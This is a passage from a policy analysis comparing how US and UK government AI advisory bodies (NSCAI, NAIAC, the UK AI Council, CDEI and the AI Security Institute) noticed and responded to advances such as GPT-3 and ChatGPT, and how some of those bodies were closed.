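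The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, the AI Commission's sister body, offers a rough comparison because it was also exempt from both laws and aimed at the same defence act. It counted 25 of its recommendations in the fiscal 2021 act. FDD puts that at 48% of the commission's 52 legislative proposals, against a historical norm of about 31% for commissions not prompted by a disaster. The AI Commission's count of more than 19 is not far behind, even though only the Solarium Commission had published its main report in time for the bill, in March 2020.

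### What the commissioners foresaw

The final report came out nine months after OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a large language model that could write fluent text, and 21 months before ChatGPT. In the overview chapter, *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the commissioners cited the GPT-3 paper and wrote that five years earlier, few would have predicted systems whose text was "almost indistinguishable from human prose". The commission therefore noticed GPT-3 within nine months and recognized that it was surprising.

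The commissioners expected the next decade of research to focus on adding existing knowledge to AI systems, finding new ways of learning, and making systems more robust and trustworthy, with work on human-machine teams at the forefront. They did not list building larger language models. They gave a modest example of what better language processing could bring, which was real-time translation for more obscure languages.

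A footnote in the same chapter shows the gap more plainly. It lists the limits of current machine learning, including that systems solve only narrow tasks and need large amounts of labelled data. Two footnotes later, the chapter cites the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, whose main finding was that a model trained on ordinary unlabelled text could do many different tasks after seeing a few examples. The commissioners had therefore cited evidence against their own footnote, but many researchers in early 2021 would have written the same one, so this is a fairly mild criticism.

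The commission did better on computing power. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation*, chapter 11 of the final report, calls for a national research infrastructure to widen access to the resources AI needs. Robert Work said in a talk covered by FedScoop that the country must keep its "two-generation" lead in computer chips. But the overview chapter ranks talent above hardware as the most essential ingredient of AI, and does not link GPT-3's abilities to the amount of computing used to produce them. A reader in 2021 would have learned that chips were strategically important, but not that language models would keep improving as companies spent more on them.

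NSCAI's warning about cyberattacks has held up. Its *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* says the government was "not prepared to defend the United States" in the coming AI era. The first problem it raises is that dependence on digital systems leaves the country open to intrusion. By 2026, models were completing AISI's simulated attacks on company networks.

### After the closing date

The Commission closed 14 months before ChatGPT was released. By then nobody had the authority to correct the footnote or the ten-year outlook, or to tell Congress which recommendations had become more important. The commissioners had planned to spend their last seven months helping the President and Congress carry out the recommendations, not revising the text.

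In return, the end date forced nominees of both parties, some of them from competing companies, to agree on 756 pages by March 2021. They approved the report unanimously, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). Andrew Moore of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft abstained on chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. A committee that expected to meet again the next year could easily have put off the harder chapters. Congress had already moved the deadline once, which gave the commissioners time to take in GPT-3. Under the original schedule, they would have finished within five months of the GPT-3 paper.

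*As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* (Miller, 2021) reported in October 2021 that the Commission's team would continue as the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), with Schmidt's own money. In September 2023, SCSP published *Generative AI* (2023), which is close to the update that the Commission could not write. It calls language models and similar systems "a step change in AI's capabilities" and a fundamentally different path for the field, and it compares the American and Chinese positions. The report came nine to ten months after ChatGPT, much slower than the Commission's eight weeks on contact tracing, though it is a full report and the earlier work was a short paper.

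SCSP has the experience of the Commission's former staff but not their official standing. Congress did not ask for its reports and has no duty to receive them. SCSP can choose its own subjects and continue for as long as its funders are willing to pay. The laws that opened the Commission to public scrutiny generally don't apply to a private think tank, which matters more when one wealthy person with interests in the industry provides the money. EPIC learned through its lawsuit that Schmidt's ethics disclosure form for the Commission was 38 pages long, when such forms are usually about a dozen. The public can't use the records law to request a similar form from SCSP.

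## The US National AI Advisory Committee since 2022

The defence act that adopted about 20 of NSCAI's recommendations also created the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC). Unlike NSCAI, NAIAC has no closing date, but its members serve fixed terms. One of the first members was Yll Bajraktari, who had run NSCAI's staff.

### The statute and the charter

The committee's legal basis is section 5104 of the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the defence act. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, lists 13 topics on which the committee must advise the President and the White House office for the National AI Initiative, a federal programme of AI research and coordination. Seven concern the Initiative itself, including its management and strategic plan. The others include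 American competitiveness, the workforce, legal accountability and the state of the science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence". That last topic covers any advance in AI, so the law never prevented the committee from taking up a new subject.

Congress asked the committee to report to the President and ten congressional committees within a year and at least every three years after that, but Section 5104 doesn't require anyone to reply.

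The section also exempts the committee from the usual two-year expiry. The *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* from NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, was filed on 13 September 2024 and runs for four years. NIST supplies the secretariat. The Commerce Secretary appoints 9 to 35 members, normally for three years, and can remove them at any time. The committee must meet at least twice a year. A federal officer approves every agenda, even though GSA's rules exempt committees that advise the President from this requirement. NIST estimated the yearly cost at $750,000 plus two full-time staff, a fraction of NSCAI's budget.

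### Sixteen months to a first meeting

The first report was due by 1 January 2022, when the committee still had no members. According to NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023), the Commerce Department called for nominations on 8 September 2021, eight months after the Act, and received 487 by the 25 October deadline. Security and conflict-of-interest checks followed. The department appointed 27 people in April 2022, and they first met on 4 May.

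The committee took 16 months to set up, more than twice the seven months NSCAI took. The advisory committee rules caused little of this delay, since the only fixed wait they imposed was 15 days' notice of the first meeting. The Act became law 19 days before a change of President, which probably explains part of the eight months that passed before the call for nominations.

The law also required a subcommittee on AI in law enforcement, which took even longer to set up. The chair approved it in May 2022, but the department did not appoint its members until April 2023, 27 months after the law was enacted.

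### The agenda when ChatGPT arrived

MeriTalk reported that the members set up five working groups at their first meeting. The groups covered trustworthy AI, research and development, the workforce, competitiveness and international cooperation, all topics from the statute's list. The research group was responsible for the clause on the state of the science.

The second meeting took place at Stanford University on 12 October 2022, seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It included a panel of outside experts for each group. The research panel discussed fair access to AI research and the need for more public money. One of its speakers, Percy Liang, directed Stanford's centre for research on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots.

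The committee had members who understood the technology, including a co-founder of Anthropic and senior executives from Google and Microsoft. But it met only twice in its first seven months, and its third meeting was on 10 February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. By the fourth meeting, on 25 April, the members had a final draft of their first report.

There are few public records of the committee's work in those months. In October 2022 the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, complained that the committee had not posted its meeting records and asked why NIST had hired a contractor to draft the reports. CAIDP found only an agenda for the February meeting. The members may well have discussed ChatGPT there, so the committee could have noticed it sooner than the documents show.

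### The Year 1 report

The report has 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions under four themes: trustworthy AI, research, the workforce and international cooperation. The members wanted federal agencies to adopt NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. They also wanted AI leaders in each agency, a shared national computing resource for researchers and easier immigration for AI experts. One recommended action, creating an international research institute, came from NSCAI's final report.

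None of the 24 actions in the committee's report is specifically about generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other content). The introduction mentions generative AI, and in the last chapter the members promise to "remain vigilant" and bring in experts. They admit that they spent the first year of their three-year term learning what advising on AI would take.

The closest thing to a mechanism for tracking AI progress is a proposed observatory that would monitor research and brief the government. The members asked that it publish its findings at least once every three years, "and ideally, more frequently". If METR's trend continued, the time horizon of the leading models would double about eight times in three years.

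Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo wanted quicker help. Nextgov's *President’s AI advisory committee says the government needs clearer leadership* (2023) reports that she asked for ways to prevent harm "this week, next month, three months, six months". The final version of the committee's first report is dated May 2023, about 16 months after the statutory deadline. Nextgov's *First AI advisory committee report stresses getting regulatory balance right* (2023) reports that it was announced on 22 June.

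### A faster second year

The committee then changed how it worked. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report* lists nine new focus areas, including the safety of generative AI, and a plan to work on shorter time frames. The members began to issue short documents on single topics instead of one long report. By April 2024 they had merged the nine areas into five working groups.

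NAIAC met four times in its first year, according to the official list of meetings in its *National AI Advisory Committee*. It then met more often, holding 18 more numbered meetings by 4 September 2024, or one every four weeks on average, including one by the law enforcement subcommittee. Most were online. At some, outside experts gave briefings, and at others the members debated drafts. NAIAC's impact sheet of May 2024 reports 26 public sessions, more than 70 experts and 18 recommendations.

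The second year's work covered three main subjects, described in NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024):

- **Civil rights.** In June 2023 the members heard from groups including the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP. In October they recommended that agencies define what discrimination by an algorithm means in their own fields and build the technical skill to act against it.
- **Procurement.** Each agency should use AI purchasing to serve its mission and include the subject in its plan for a presidential transition. A second recommendation, in May 2024, asked for more authority and money for agencies to buy AI responsibly.
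- **Safety.** The members proposed a rapid response team drawn from several agencies, a trial system for reporting harm caused by AI, and more support for the new US AI Safety Institute at NIST. In March 2024 they questioned 15 experts on how to test AI for safety, and findings followed in May.

### Notice and advice lags

The committee's first dated work on generative AI is the draft report of 25 April 2023, 4.8 months after ChatGPT's release. Its first recommendation on the subject, *Generative AI Away from the Frontier*, dated October 2023, calls for the government to encourage risk assessments of widely available models as well as the most advanced ones. The committee probably adopted it on 19 October, at its only public meeting that month.

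NIST launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024), and in December the committee recommended how to implement it. By contrast, NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), which lists everything the committee had published by 21 January 2025, has no title on reasoning models.

| Change | First recorded work | First recommendation | Notice lag | Advice lag |
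|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 25 April 2023 | 19 October 2023 | 4.8 months | 5.8 months |
| US AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | 13 December 2023 | 13 December 2023 | Up to 6 weeks | None |
| OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | None by January 2025 | None by January 2025 | Over 4 months | Not applicable |

The first advice lag somewhat overstates the committee's delay, because members published answers to common questions about generative AI in August 2023. That paper explains the technology and its risks but makes no recommendations. The second row makes the committee look faster than it was, because a group of members had already been working on safety since the summer. The fuller findings of May 2024 came about six months after the institute's launch.

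The committee responded much faster to government action than to changes in the technology. It published a statement supporting President Biden's executive order on AI within a month of its signing on 30 October 2023. Monthly meetings helped, and a statement of support takes less work than an analysis of a new kind of model. The committee was still meeting often when OpenAI released o1, but by then it had turned to police use of AI and AI's effects on workers.

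Even NAIAC's October 2023 findings on future risks, *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), rely partly on months-old news. On the risk that users could persuade a model to ignore its safety rules, the members cite a February 2023 news story about ChatGPT.

### What the government took up

Biden's executive order on AI is the committee's best claim to influence. It came 4.3 months after the announcement of the Year 1 report and 6.2 months after the public draft. The order required a chief AI officer at each agency, created a White House council on AI, expanded the use of NIST's framework and started a trial of the shared computing resource. The committee's second report lists these steps alongside its own recommendations.

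A match between a committee recommendation and a step in the executive order does not show that the committee caused the step. The order credits the plan for the computing resource to a separate task force, which published it in January 2023, and the committee only urged the White House to carry it out. Some matches are also loose. The committee asked for a new university to train civil servants in digital skills, while the corresponding passage of the order directs officials to identify where the government most needs AI talent.

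The later, shorter documents did worse. The second report marks only one of the ten separate recommendations from August to December 2023 as implemented, the one on the AI Safety Institute, which NIST had launched the month before the committee recommended implementing it. Five months is a short time for an agency to act on the other nine, but by January 2025 the members were again asking for a national AI literacy campaign, first proposed in November 2023, and a properly funded National AI Initiative Office, first proposed in the Year 1 report.

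### The vote of January 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025 and signed his own three days later. On 28 January the committee approved ten priority recommendations for the new administration. FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* (2025) describes a friendly meeting at which the chair, Miriam Vogel, praised the administration for committing to AI so early.

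*NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025), by the law firm Akin Gump, lists the ten headings of the committee's draft recommendations: the workforce, literacy, education, science, health, government, small business, governance, "AI for the American People" and law enforcement. Competitiveness comes first among the themes that connect them. Civil rights, a main subject of the committee's second year, is not a heading. Under governance, the members asked Congress and the administration to give the AI Safety Institute a legal basis and more money. They also suggested that the President announce a list of AI priorities at a summit in Paris in February, about two weeks later.

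The committee had adapted quickly to a new President. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee hearing paper, shows that some later policies resemble the committee's advice. President Trump created a task force on AI education in April 2025. The committee had proposed a public call for comments, and the administration drew on more than 10,000 public comments for its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it new tasks. House staff noted that many of a congressional task force's 89 recommendations matched the plan, but did not mention the committee in that passage.

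### Expired terms and no meetings

The meeting at which the committee voted appears to have been its last public one. The department had appointed the original members together for three years, so the terms of the 23 who remained all ended in April 2025, three months after the new President took office. That left the four members whom Raimondo had appointed in September 2024 for terms ending in September 2027, but the charter requires at least nine. The terms of the subcommittee's members ended in March 2026.

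NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, a page updated on 22 July 2026, lists no scheduled meetings. NIST still invites nominations there and tells candidates that members may be asked about topics in the AI Action Plan. It names current members only on request, so the department may have appointed replacements without announcing them. The charter remains valid until September 2028 unless the government ends it earlier. Even if the May 2024 report counts toward the three-year reporting requirement, another is due by May 2027.

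Congress may decide the advisory committee's future first. The House Science Committee held a hearing on 14 January 2026 to prepare a bill to reauthorize the National AI Initiative Act. Section 5104 of that Act created the advisory committee, so lawmakers could use the bill to revive it, change its duties or abolish it.

### Slow procedure or no duty to answer

The committee may have had limited effect because it worked too slowly, and the dates support this for 2023. Its first recommendation on generative AI came 11 days before Biden signed the order, probably too late to change a long text that many agencies had already reviewed. If the members had started in early January 2023 and needed the same 5.8 months, they would have finished around the start of July, almost four months before the signing.

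But the delay came mostly from the committee's own calendar, since the same law applied whether the committee met every four months or every four weeks. The links in NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025) show that in the summer of 2024 the government published notices 15 to 21 days before meetings, close to the legal minimum. The committee could still meet monthly with part-time members and two staff.

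The other explanation, which fits the record after October 2023 better, is that nobody was required to respond to the committee's recommendations. The committee was then at its fastest, yet it could not point to a clear case of a new recommendation that changed a decision. In January 2025 it delivered advice eight days after the inauguration, and its members' terms ran out three months later, so more speed would hardly have helped.

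The President may have a weak duty to answer, because presidents have a year to respond to public reports from presidential committees. If the ten priorities count as such a report, the response was due around the end of January 2026. But the charter lets an official control the agenda, as in an ordinary agency committee, so the administration could argue that the duty does not apply.

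## The UK AI Council and the taskforce that replaced it

The members of the UK's AI Council wrote to a minister about large language models within five weeks of ChatGPT's release, while the US committee took almost five months to record any work on generative AI. By the end of March 2023 the British government had announced a taskforce on these models, and in June it ended the Council despite its members' quick response. Both the speed of that response and the Council's closure need explaining.

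### Terms of reference

The idea for the AI Council came from a 2017 review of the AI industry co-chaired by Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton. According to slides on the AI Council's *AI Roadmap* (2021), the review recommended a council in October 2017 and the government set one up in 2019. Minutes from the AI Council (2019) show that at a workshop on 5 December 2019 the chair described progress since the last meeting, so the members had met at least once by then. The first meeting therefore came between 14 and 26 months after the recommendation. The government probably took less time than that to set up the council, counting from when it accepted the idea.

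The AI Council had no basis in statute, so ministers could end it without asking Parliament. Ministers from the business and digital departments approved its terms of reference, under which it was to advise on the responsible adoption of AI, share research expertise, work on public perception and look out for new AI technologies. Members volunteered as individuals for terms of up to three years, with a presumption that nobody would serve more than two. The Office for AI, a joint unit of the two departments, supplied the secretariat and advised members on their priorities, which they agreed once a year. The Council was supposed to meet every quarter.

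Each member of the AI Council was expected to work about two days a quarter. The UK government's *AI Council* page lists 19 members, who together would have worked about 150 days a year, less than one full-time employee. They included the chief operating officer of the AI company DeepMind and senior figures from BT, Mastercard and the universities. But 150 days is too little time to test a model, or to write a long report without help from the members' own staff.

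The same page lists three areas of focus: public understanding of AI, skills, and legal frameworks for sharing data. None of them concerns what AI systems can do, but the terms did cover new technologies, and members could take one up without waiting for a minister to ask. The Council was also more entitled to a response than most US federal committees. Departments had to respond to any recommendation at the next Council meeting, which on a quarterly schedule means within about three months.

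### A roadmap for the next 10 to 50 years

The Council published its main report, the *AI Roadmap*, on 6 January 2021 (AI Council, 2021). The members had started work in June 2020, within weeks of OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, and drew on the views of more than 100 other experts. They made 16 recommendations on research, skills, data and public trust, and the adoption of AI. Above all, they wanted the government to write a national AI strategy. They also wanted a ten-year programme of AI training and long-term public money for the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. They wrote that the government should be planning for "the next 10-50 years".

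The Roadmap has nothing on language models, GPT-3 or generative AI. Natural language processing appears once, in a list of fields that machine learning had greatly advanced. The omission is strange because the members had identified much of what made GPT-3 work. They wrote that recent advances came from increasing data sets, networks and computing power "by factors of a million or more". But they did not expect this to remain the main path. They thought some of the next generation of AI would need much smaller data sets, and they hoped the Turing Institute could help Britain "leap-frog" the machine learning of the day. NSCAI's commissioners, who were finishing their report at the same time, made a similar mistake but cited the GPT-3 paper.

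The members had time to include GPT-3. One footnote cites a November 2020 announcement about AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, so they were still adding news in the last two months. They probably left GPT-3 out because it did not yet look important for a plan about skills, data and adoption.

The long view was reasonable for much of what the Roadmap covers. The members thought that building AI into the school curriculum could take a decade, and ChatGPT did not make that advice worse. The government took up advice from the Roadmap about eight months after its publication, in the National AI Strategy of September 2021. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which took over AI policy in early 2023, later credited the Council with a key role in the strategy (*AI Council*, 2023).

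### The agenda in 2022

By 2022 the members were mostly helping officials carry out that strategy. At an hour-long online meeting on 28 April, they discussed how to monitor progress on the strategy and a planned white paper (a statement of government policy) on regulating AI (AI Council, 2022 minutes). They wanted rules that would encourage innovation and fit with the reform of data protection law. Eleven members attended and nine sent apologies.

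The meeting of 27 September 2022 lasted two hours and had five items, listed in the AI Council (2022) minutes for that day:

- the priorities of the new government
- the approach to regulation
- a Turing Institute report on regulators' ability to deal with AI
- progress on the strategy
- public funding for AI research

None of the five agenda items was about language models. Officials or public bodies presented all of them, and the members commented. The members also agreed to set up a subcommittee on skills and to send the government a note on where to focus in the coming year. A committee with such an agenda can be busy and useful to its department but still have no time set aside for anyone to bring up a new kind of model.

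Some members were already thinking about language models. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who was at the September meeting, told a House of Lords inquiry a year later that he had first tried to give advice on this area in "September", presumably September 2022 (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Hall told the same inquiry that members had known the technology was coming and had plans for it before ChatGPT. The minutes may omit some of this because they are short summaries that don't record who said what.

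### The memo of December 2022

The first document on the subject is the AI Council's draft *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022). The website of mlatcl, a Cambridge research group, describes it as a letter to the Science Minister. The Council's members warned that Britain was behind, and that without action the government risked "handing the keys" to an important technology to companies overseas. They wanted Britain to build its own capability in language models. They suggested that the government could begin by becoming an early customer for existing models and using its purchasing to help British companies grow. They formally recommended examining the options and drawing up a plan, but named no sum of money.

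The memo does not mention ChatGPT, and its example of recent progress is GPT-3. This supports Hall's account that the members' interest predated ChatGPT. ChatGPT may have sped up the memo and made ministers more willing to read it.

One of the members' warnings was that within two to five years language models could scan software for weaknesses and write code to exploit them as they went. That warning has held up well. About three and a half years later, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded AISI's trends for cyberattack tasks.

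The Council produced the memo quickly partly because it had few procedures to follow. A US federal committee would have had to announce a meeting 15 days ahead and adopt the text there, normally in public, whereas the Council could write directly to a minister. The Council also had help, since mlatcl lists the memo among the outputs with a substantial Cambridge contribution. Lawrence's colleagues may have done a good part of the drafting. If so, the Council's speed depended on one member's research group.

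The disadvantage was secrecy. In October 2023 Hall still would not tell the Lords what the Council had written, because the letter was not public. The Council's terms included a presumption of openness, but outsiders could not assess this advice while ministers were acting on it.

### A taskforce and a briefing

In March 2023 the government announced a taskforce on foundation models. In the same month Council members held a workshop with people from government, allied countries, universities, industry and civil society. Five of them then wrote a longer briefing. In it, Lawrence, Goldstaub and colleagues (2023), in *The UK foundation models opportunity*, set out seven functions that the country needed:

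1. Test foundation models rigorously.
2. Build responsible practices into their development.
3. Help British companies grow.
4. Encourage adoption where society needs it.
5. Provide infrastructure for open research.
6. Work with other countries.
7. Secure access to the most advanced AI for national security.

An annex covers the testing function in more detail and models it on the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which the United States created in 1915 when it feared losing its lead in aircraft to Europe. NACA did not build aircraft, but by the Second World War it ran a site in Virginia where engineers and test pilots tried out each new aircraft before the military used it. It eventually became part of the space agency NASA. Lawrence and colleagues liked NACA's ability to change focus when needs changed, and proposed a similar "proving ground" for AI models that companies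 had built.

According to the AI Council (2023) minutes, the head of the new taskforce told the Council on 26 April 2023 that the taskforce would get an initial £100 million. The members welcomed the taskforce and offered to keep helping. The minutes contain no formal reply to the December memo, although the taskforce could be seen as one.

The table gives the lags. Most of the documents carry only a month, so several of the figures are ranges.

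| Advice | Notice lag | Advice lag | Uptake lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Roadmap*, January 2021 | Not a response to one change | 7 months | About 8 months, to the National AI Strategy |
| Memo, December 2022, counted from ChatGPT | Under 5 weeks | None | 2 to 4 months, to the taskforce |
| Memo, December 2022, counted from the GPT-3 paper | About 31 months | None | 2 to 4 months, to the taskforce |
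| Briefing, April 2023, counted from ChatGPT | Under 5 weeks | 3 to 5 months | 6 to 7 months, to the AI Safety Institute |

The second row is the best result of any committee so far, but it somewhat overstates the Council's speed. Anyone who read the GPT-3 paper in 2020 could have seen that language models had changed, and measured from that paper the Council was very late. By comparison, NSCAI took nine months to cite it. The advice lag of zero is also a little too low, because the members must have worked on the memo before they finished it.

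The uptake lags show only that a decision followed the advice, not that the advice caused it. According to Hall, the Turing Institute had also raised language models with the government, and by March 2023 newspapers were covering ChatGPT widely. The memo probably helped, since the members had asked for something close to a taskforce that would consider a British language model. But a government under this much pressure might well have set up something similar without their advice.

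### Reasons for closing the Council

The Council met for the last time on 21 June 2023. The AI Council (2023) minutes show that the Secretary of State thanked the members and said their terms were ending. A senior official then said the department wanted a "more flexible" structure, in which experts from across technology would advise on particular issues when asked. Council members would be invited to join. They replied that any new structure should be agile, look ahead for new developments and provide "critical challenge". The department announced the Council's closure on 7 July.

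The end of members' terms does little to explain why the Council closed. The department's notice cites the three-year limit but does not mention that members could serve a second term. The Council was four years old, so its founding members must already have stayed past their first term, and a full second term would have lasted until 2025. The government could also have appointed new members. The fixed term gave ministers a convenient time and a polite reason to close the Council, much as the two-year limit does for officials in the United States.

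Flexibility is a better reason. The new department covered all of science and technology, and a council on AI alone could not advise on most of that. A pool also lets an official with a question about AI and biology phone a biologist that afternoon, instead of convening 19 people who mostly know about other things. American agencies do the same when they ask experts for individual opinions.

But experts in a pool mostly answer the questions officials put to them, and the Council's best work in its last year was on a question that, as far as the record shows, nobody in government had asked. A pool member can still write to a minister unprompted, but the letter carries only one person's authority. Hall told the Lords that officials get to know a fixed group over three years, which she thought was much healthier than consulting a pool.

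Disagreement about priorities may have mattered too. On 6 June, two weeks before the last meeting, Lawrence (2023) wrote to the Secretary of State to warn against "simplistic narratives around existential threats". Lawrence wanted ministers to concentrate on practical measures already under way, such as the Online Safety Bill and a standard for publishing details of the algorithms that public bodies use. The government was instead turning its attention to the risks of the most advanced models and a global summit on AI safety, a change Hall called "the March pivot".

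The letter probably did not cause the closure, because the government had already promised in its March 2023 white paper to review the Council's role, and officials had a replacement planned by 21 June. Most likely, the government no longer thought a part-time council set up by two other departments was worth renewing once it had a taskforce with staff, money and the Prime Minister's attention. The Council's members had noticed language models early, but that did not make them useful for the next job, which was to test the models.

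### The promised pool

It is doubtful that the pool existed in 2023. On 17 October, Hall told the Communications and Digital Committee that members had received letters about it but that she had heard nothing since the summer (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Nine days later, the minister Paul Scully said in a written parliamentary answer that the department "will be establishing" the wider group, almost what officials had said four months earlier (Scully, *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, 2023). But in September a department spokesperson had told reporters that it was already drawing on a broader group of experts, so the officials' accounts do not quite agree.

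It is unclear whether the department later formed the pool. None of these statements identifies a member or chair, or includes terms of reference. Without these details or minutes, an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the pool exists.

Hall's evidence on the consequences needs some care, since she was arguing for the return of a body she had belonged to. Her main claim, that no independent board was now raising AI issues with the government, is slightly too strong. Another witness, Muffy Calder, sat on the Prime Minister's Council for Science and Technology, which had written to the government that year about the value of public data for language models. But that council advises on all of science, and nobody else had the job of monitoring the whole AI strategy.

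Hall also said that skills, adoption by business and public awareness were getting less attention. As far as she knew, she was still the national AI skills champion, but she no longer received updates on skills. Jeremy Silver, who ran a public agency that helps companies use new technology, said that officials had left other work to prepare for the summit. Both added that research funding and a programme to bring AI into industry were continuing. Hall also cited the UK's fall from third to fourth place in an international index of AI readiness. That is weak evidence, because a country's rank depends on years of investment and the Council had been gone for only four months.

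### The data ethics board

The advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government unit on the trustworthy use of data and AI, also closed that September. The board had eight members, with Lawrence as interim chair. The CDEI dealt with systems already in use, such as algorithms that help officials decide about benefits. Ministers had announced the board's new membership on 10 September 2021, in the UK Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021) statement, and it closed one day short of two years later, on 9 September 2023.

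In June 2023 the board also discussed an exercise in which testers would try to make language models misbehave, according to CDEI's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Minutes* (2023). At their last meeting, on 5 September, members worried that the summit and the taskforce were taking staff away from the work on algorithmic transparency. They also told the visiting minister that the government should define "safety", according to the CDEI minutes. Officials had explained that for the summit the word meant long-term risks from the most advanced AI, and members feared that this framing would divide people.

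The board closed for almost the same reasons as the Council. Camrose (2023), in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, told the House of Lords that the fixed terms had ended and the unit would use a broader pool of expertise. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reported that the government had made no public announcement. One member had assumed the board would continue and learned otherwise at short notice in about August. Lawrence said nobody had discussed the decision with the chair. The government's farewell note, CDEI's *Championing responsible innovation* (2023), came out on 26 September, 17 days after the closure.

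Members of this board had gone through the standard public appointments process, but the pool had no such process. The government had now lost two bodies that gave AI advice, kept minutes and could raise awkward subjects on their own initiative, and Lawrence had lost a seat on each within 12 weeks.

### The taskforce's first eleven weeks

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, took over as chair of the taskforce around the end of June 2023, within days of the Council's last meeting. By then the taskforce was more than three months old. Hogarth told the Lords on 12 September that the department had started with one researcher with a machine learning background, who had left a PhD to advise the Secretary of State. Eleven weeks later the taskforce had ten people with expertise in the most advanced models.

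Ten researchers working full time provide about 2,200 days a year, roughly 15 times what the Council's members gave. Most of the initial £100 million was going on recruitment, but Hogarth still found it hard to hire researchers because companies were offering them ten times as much. He reported to the Prime Minister as well as to the Secretary of State. A council that meets the Secretaries of State once a year can't get its advice taken up as readily.

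Hogarth argued that the taskforce was needed because companies were "marking their own homework". OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for dangers and published the results itself. Hogarth thought the effort was sincere but the arrangement couldn't continue. He believed the government needed people who could run their own tests, starting with the risk that a model might help someone carry out a cyberattack or biological attack. He also wanted these researchers to work with the state's existing security experts, which a council of outsiders would have found very hard to do.

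The choice had drawbacks, and Lawrence explained one at the same hearing using the idea of absorptive capacity, an organization's ability to take in outside knowledge. A central group of specialists learns a new technology quickly but struggles to spread it through the rest of the organization. People who work next to the users spread it better. Lawrence had worked on machine learning at Amazon, which took the second approach, and asked how a car parts maker in Rotherham or the National Health Service would get access to these tools. On this view, the taskforce addressed only part of the problem well. It was also small, as Lawrence said its £100 million was spread over five years. That is £20 million a year, or about 0.3% of what the national research funder spends.

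The taskforce's purpose had also changed. Hall recalled that it was originally meant to decide whether Britain should develop its own language models. By September it had changed its name from the Foundation Model Taskforce to the Frontier AI Taskforce and was concentrating on safety. Of the seven functions in the April briefing, testing and national security had become its main work. Hogarth said the taskforce would turn to the opportunities once the dangers were under control.

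### What the institute can do and who can challenge it

In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and in 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). In 2026, its full-time staff allowed it to revise its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks after only three months, a period in which the AI Council would normally have met once. They could also run their own simulated attacks when AISI received the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, whereas a council could only have read about the results.

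Testers can also notice changes that the public can't see. The Council's members could notice ChatGPT because everybody could use it, but only people with access to the newer version of Mythos Preview could see what had changed. For changes like that, a committee's notice lag is at least as long as its technical sources take to report them. This is a good reason for a government to have a unit like AISI, whatever else it sets up.

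Staff are less well placed to question their own instructions, because AISI's researchers work for a department and ministers decide what the institute is for. In September 2023 the taskforce did have an advisory board, which included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment. It also included two serving officials, the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser. Baroness Harding, a member of the Lords committee, pointed out that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth replied that it was early days and that one member was a family doctor. A board like this can advise well on testing for cyber risks, but its members are unlikely to argue that the government should spend the effort on skills instead.

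The word "safety" is a small example of why outside challenge is useful. The data ethics board warned in September 2023, four days before it closed, that the word was ambiguous. The government put the word in the institute's name two months later and removed it in 2025.

Parliament can ask such questions too, and the Lords inquiry asked them well. But the inquiry held its first hearing more than nine months after ChatGPT's release, and a select committee moves on to another subject once it finishes its report.

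NACA is an example of another arrangement, in which an outside committee oversees a laboratory. The aviation pioneer Orville Wright sat on the committee while young engineers and pilots did the work. Lawrence and colleagues proposed a laboratory and offered the Council's help. The government set up something like the laboratory but closed the Council. Keeping the Council as well would have cost very little, since its members were volunteers with a small secretariat. The members could have met quarterly to hear the testers' findings and point out what the testers were missing.

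The government still uses councils with fixed terms. One of its later ones, the AI Energy Council, meets quarterly, keeps the same members for its whole term and devotes each meeting to one of a few chosen topics. The Secretaries of State for technology and energy chair it together, so its advice should reach ministers with almost no delay. But members who think the ministers have chosen the wrong topics will have to say so in a meeting the ministers run.

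## Scientific advice to the UK government during COVID-19

The pool of experts that ministers promised in place of the AI Council resembles an older British body, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which has no permanent members or annual programme. The government activates SAGE for one emergency and closes it afterwards. During the COVID-19 pandemic, SAGE met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, about once a week, while the AI Council was supposed to meet quarterly.

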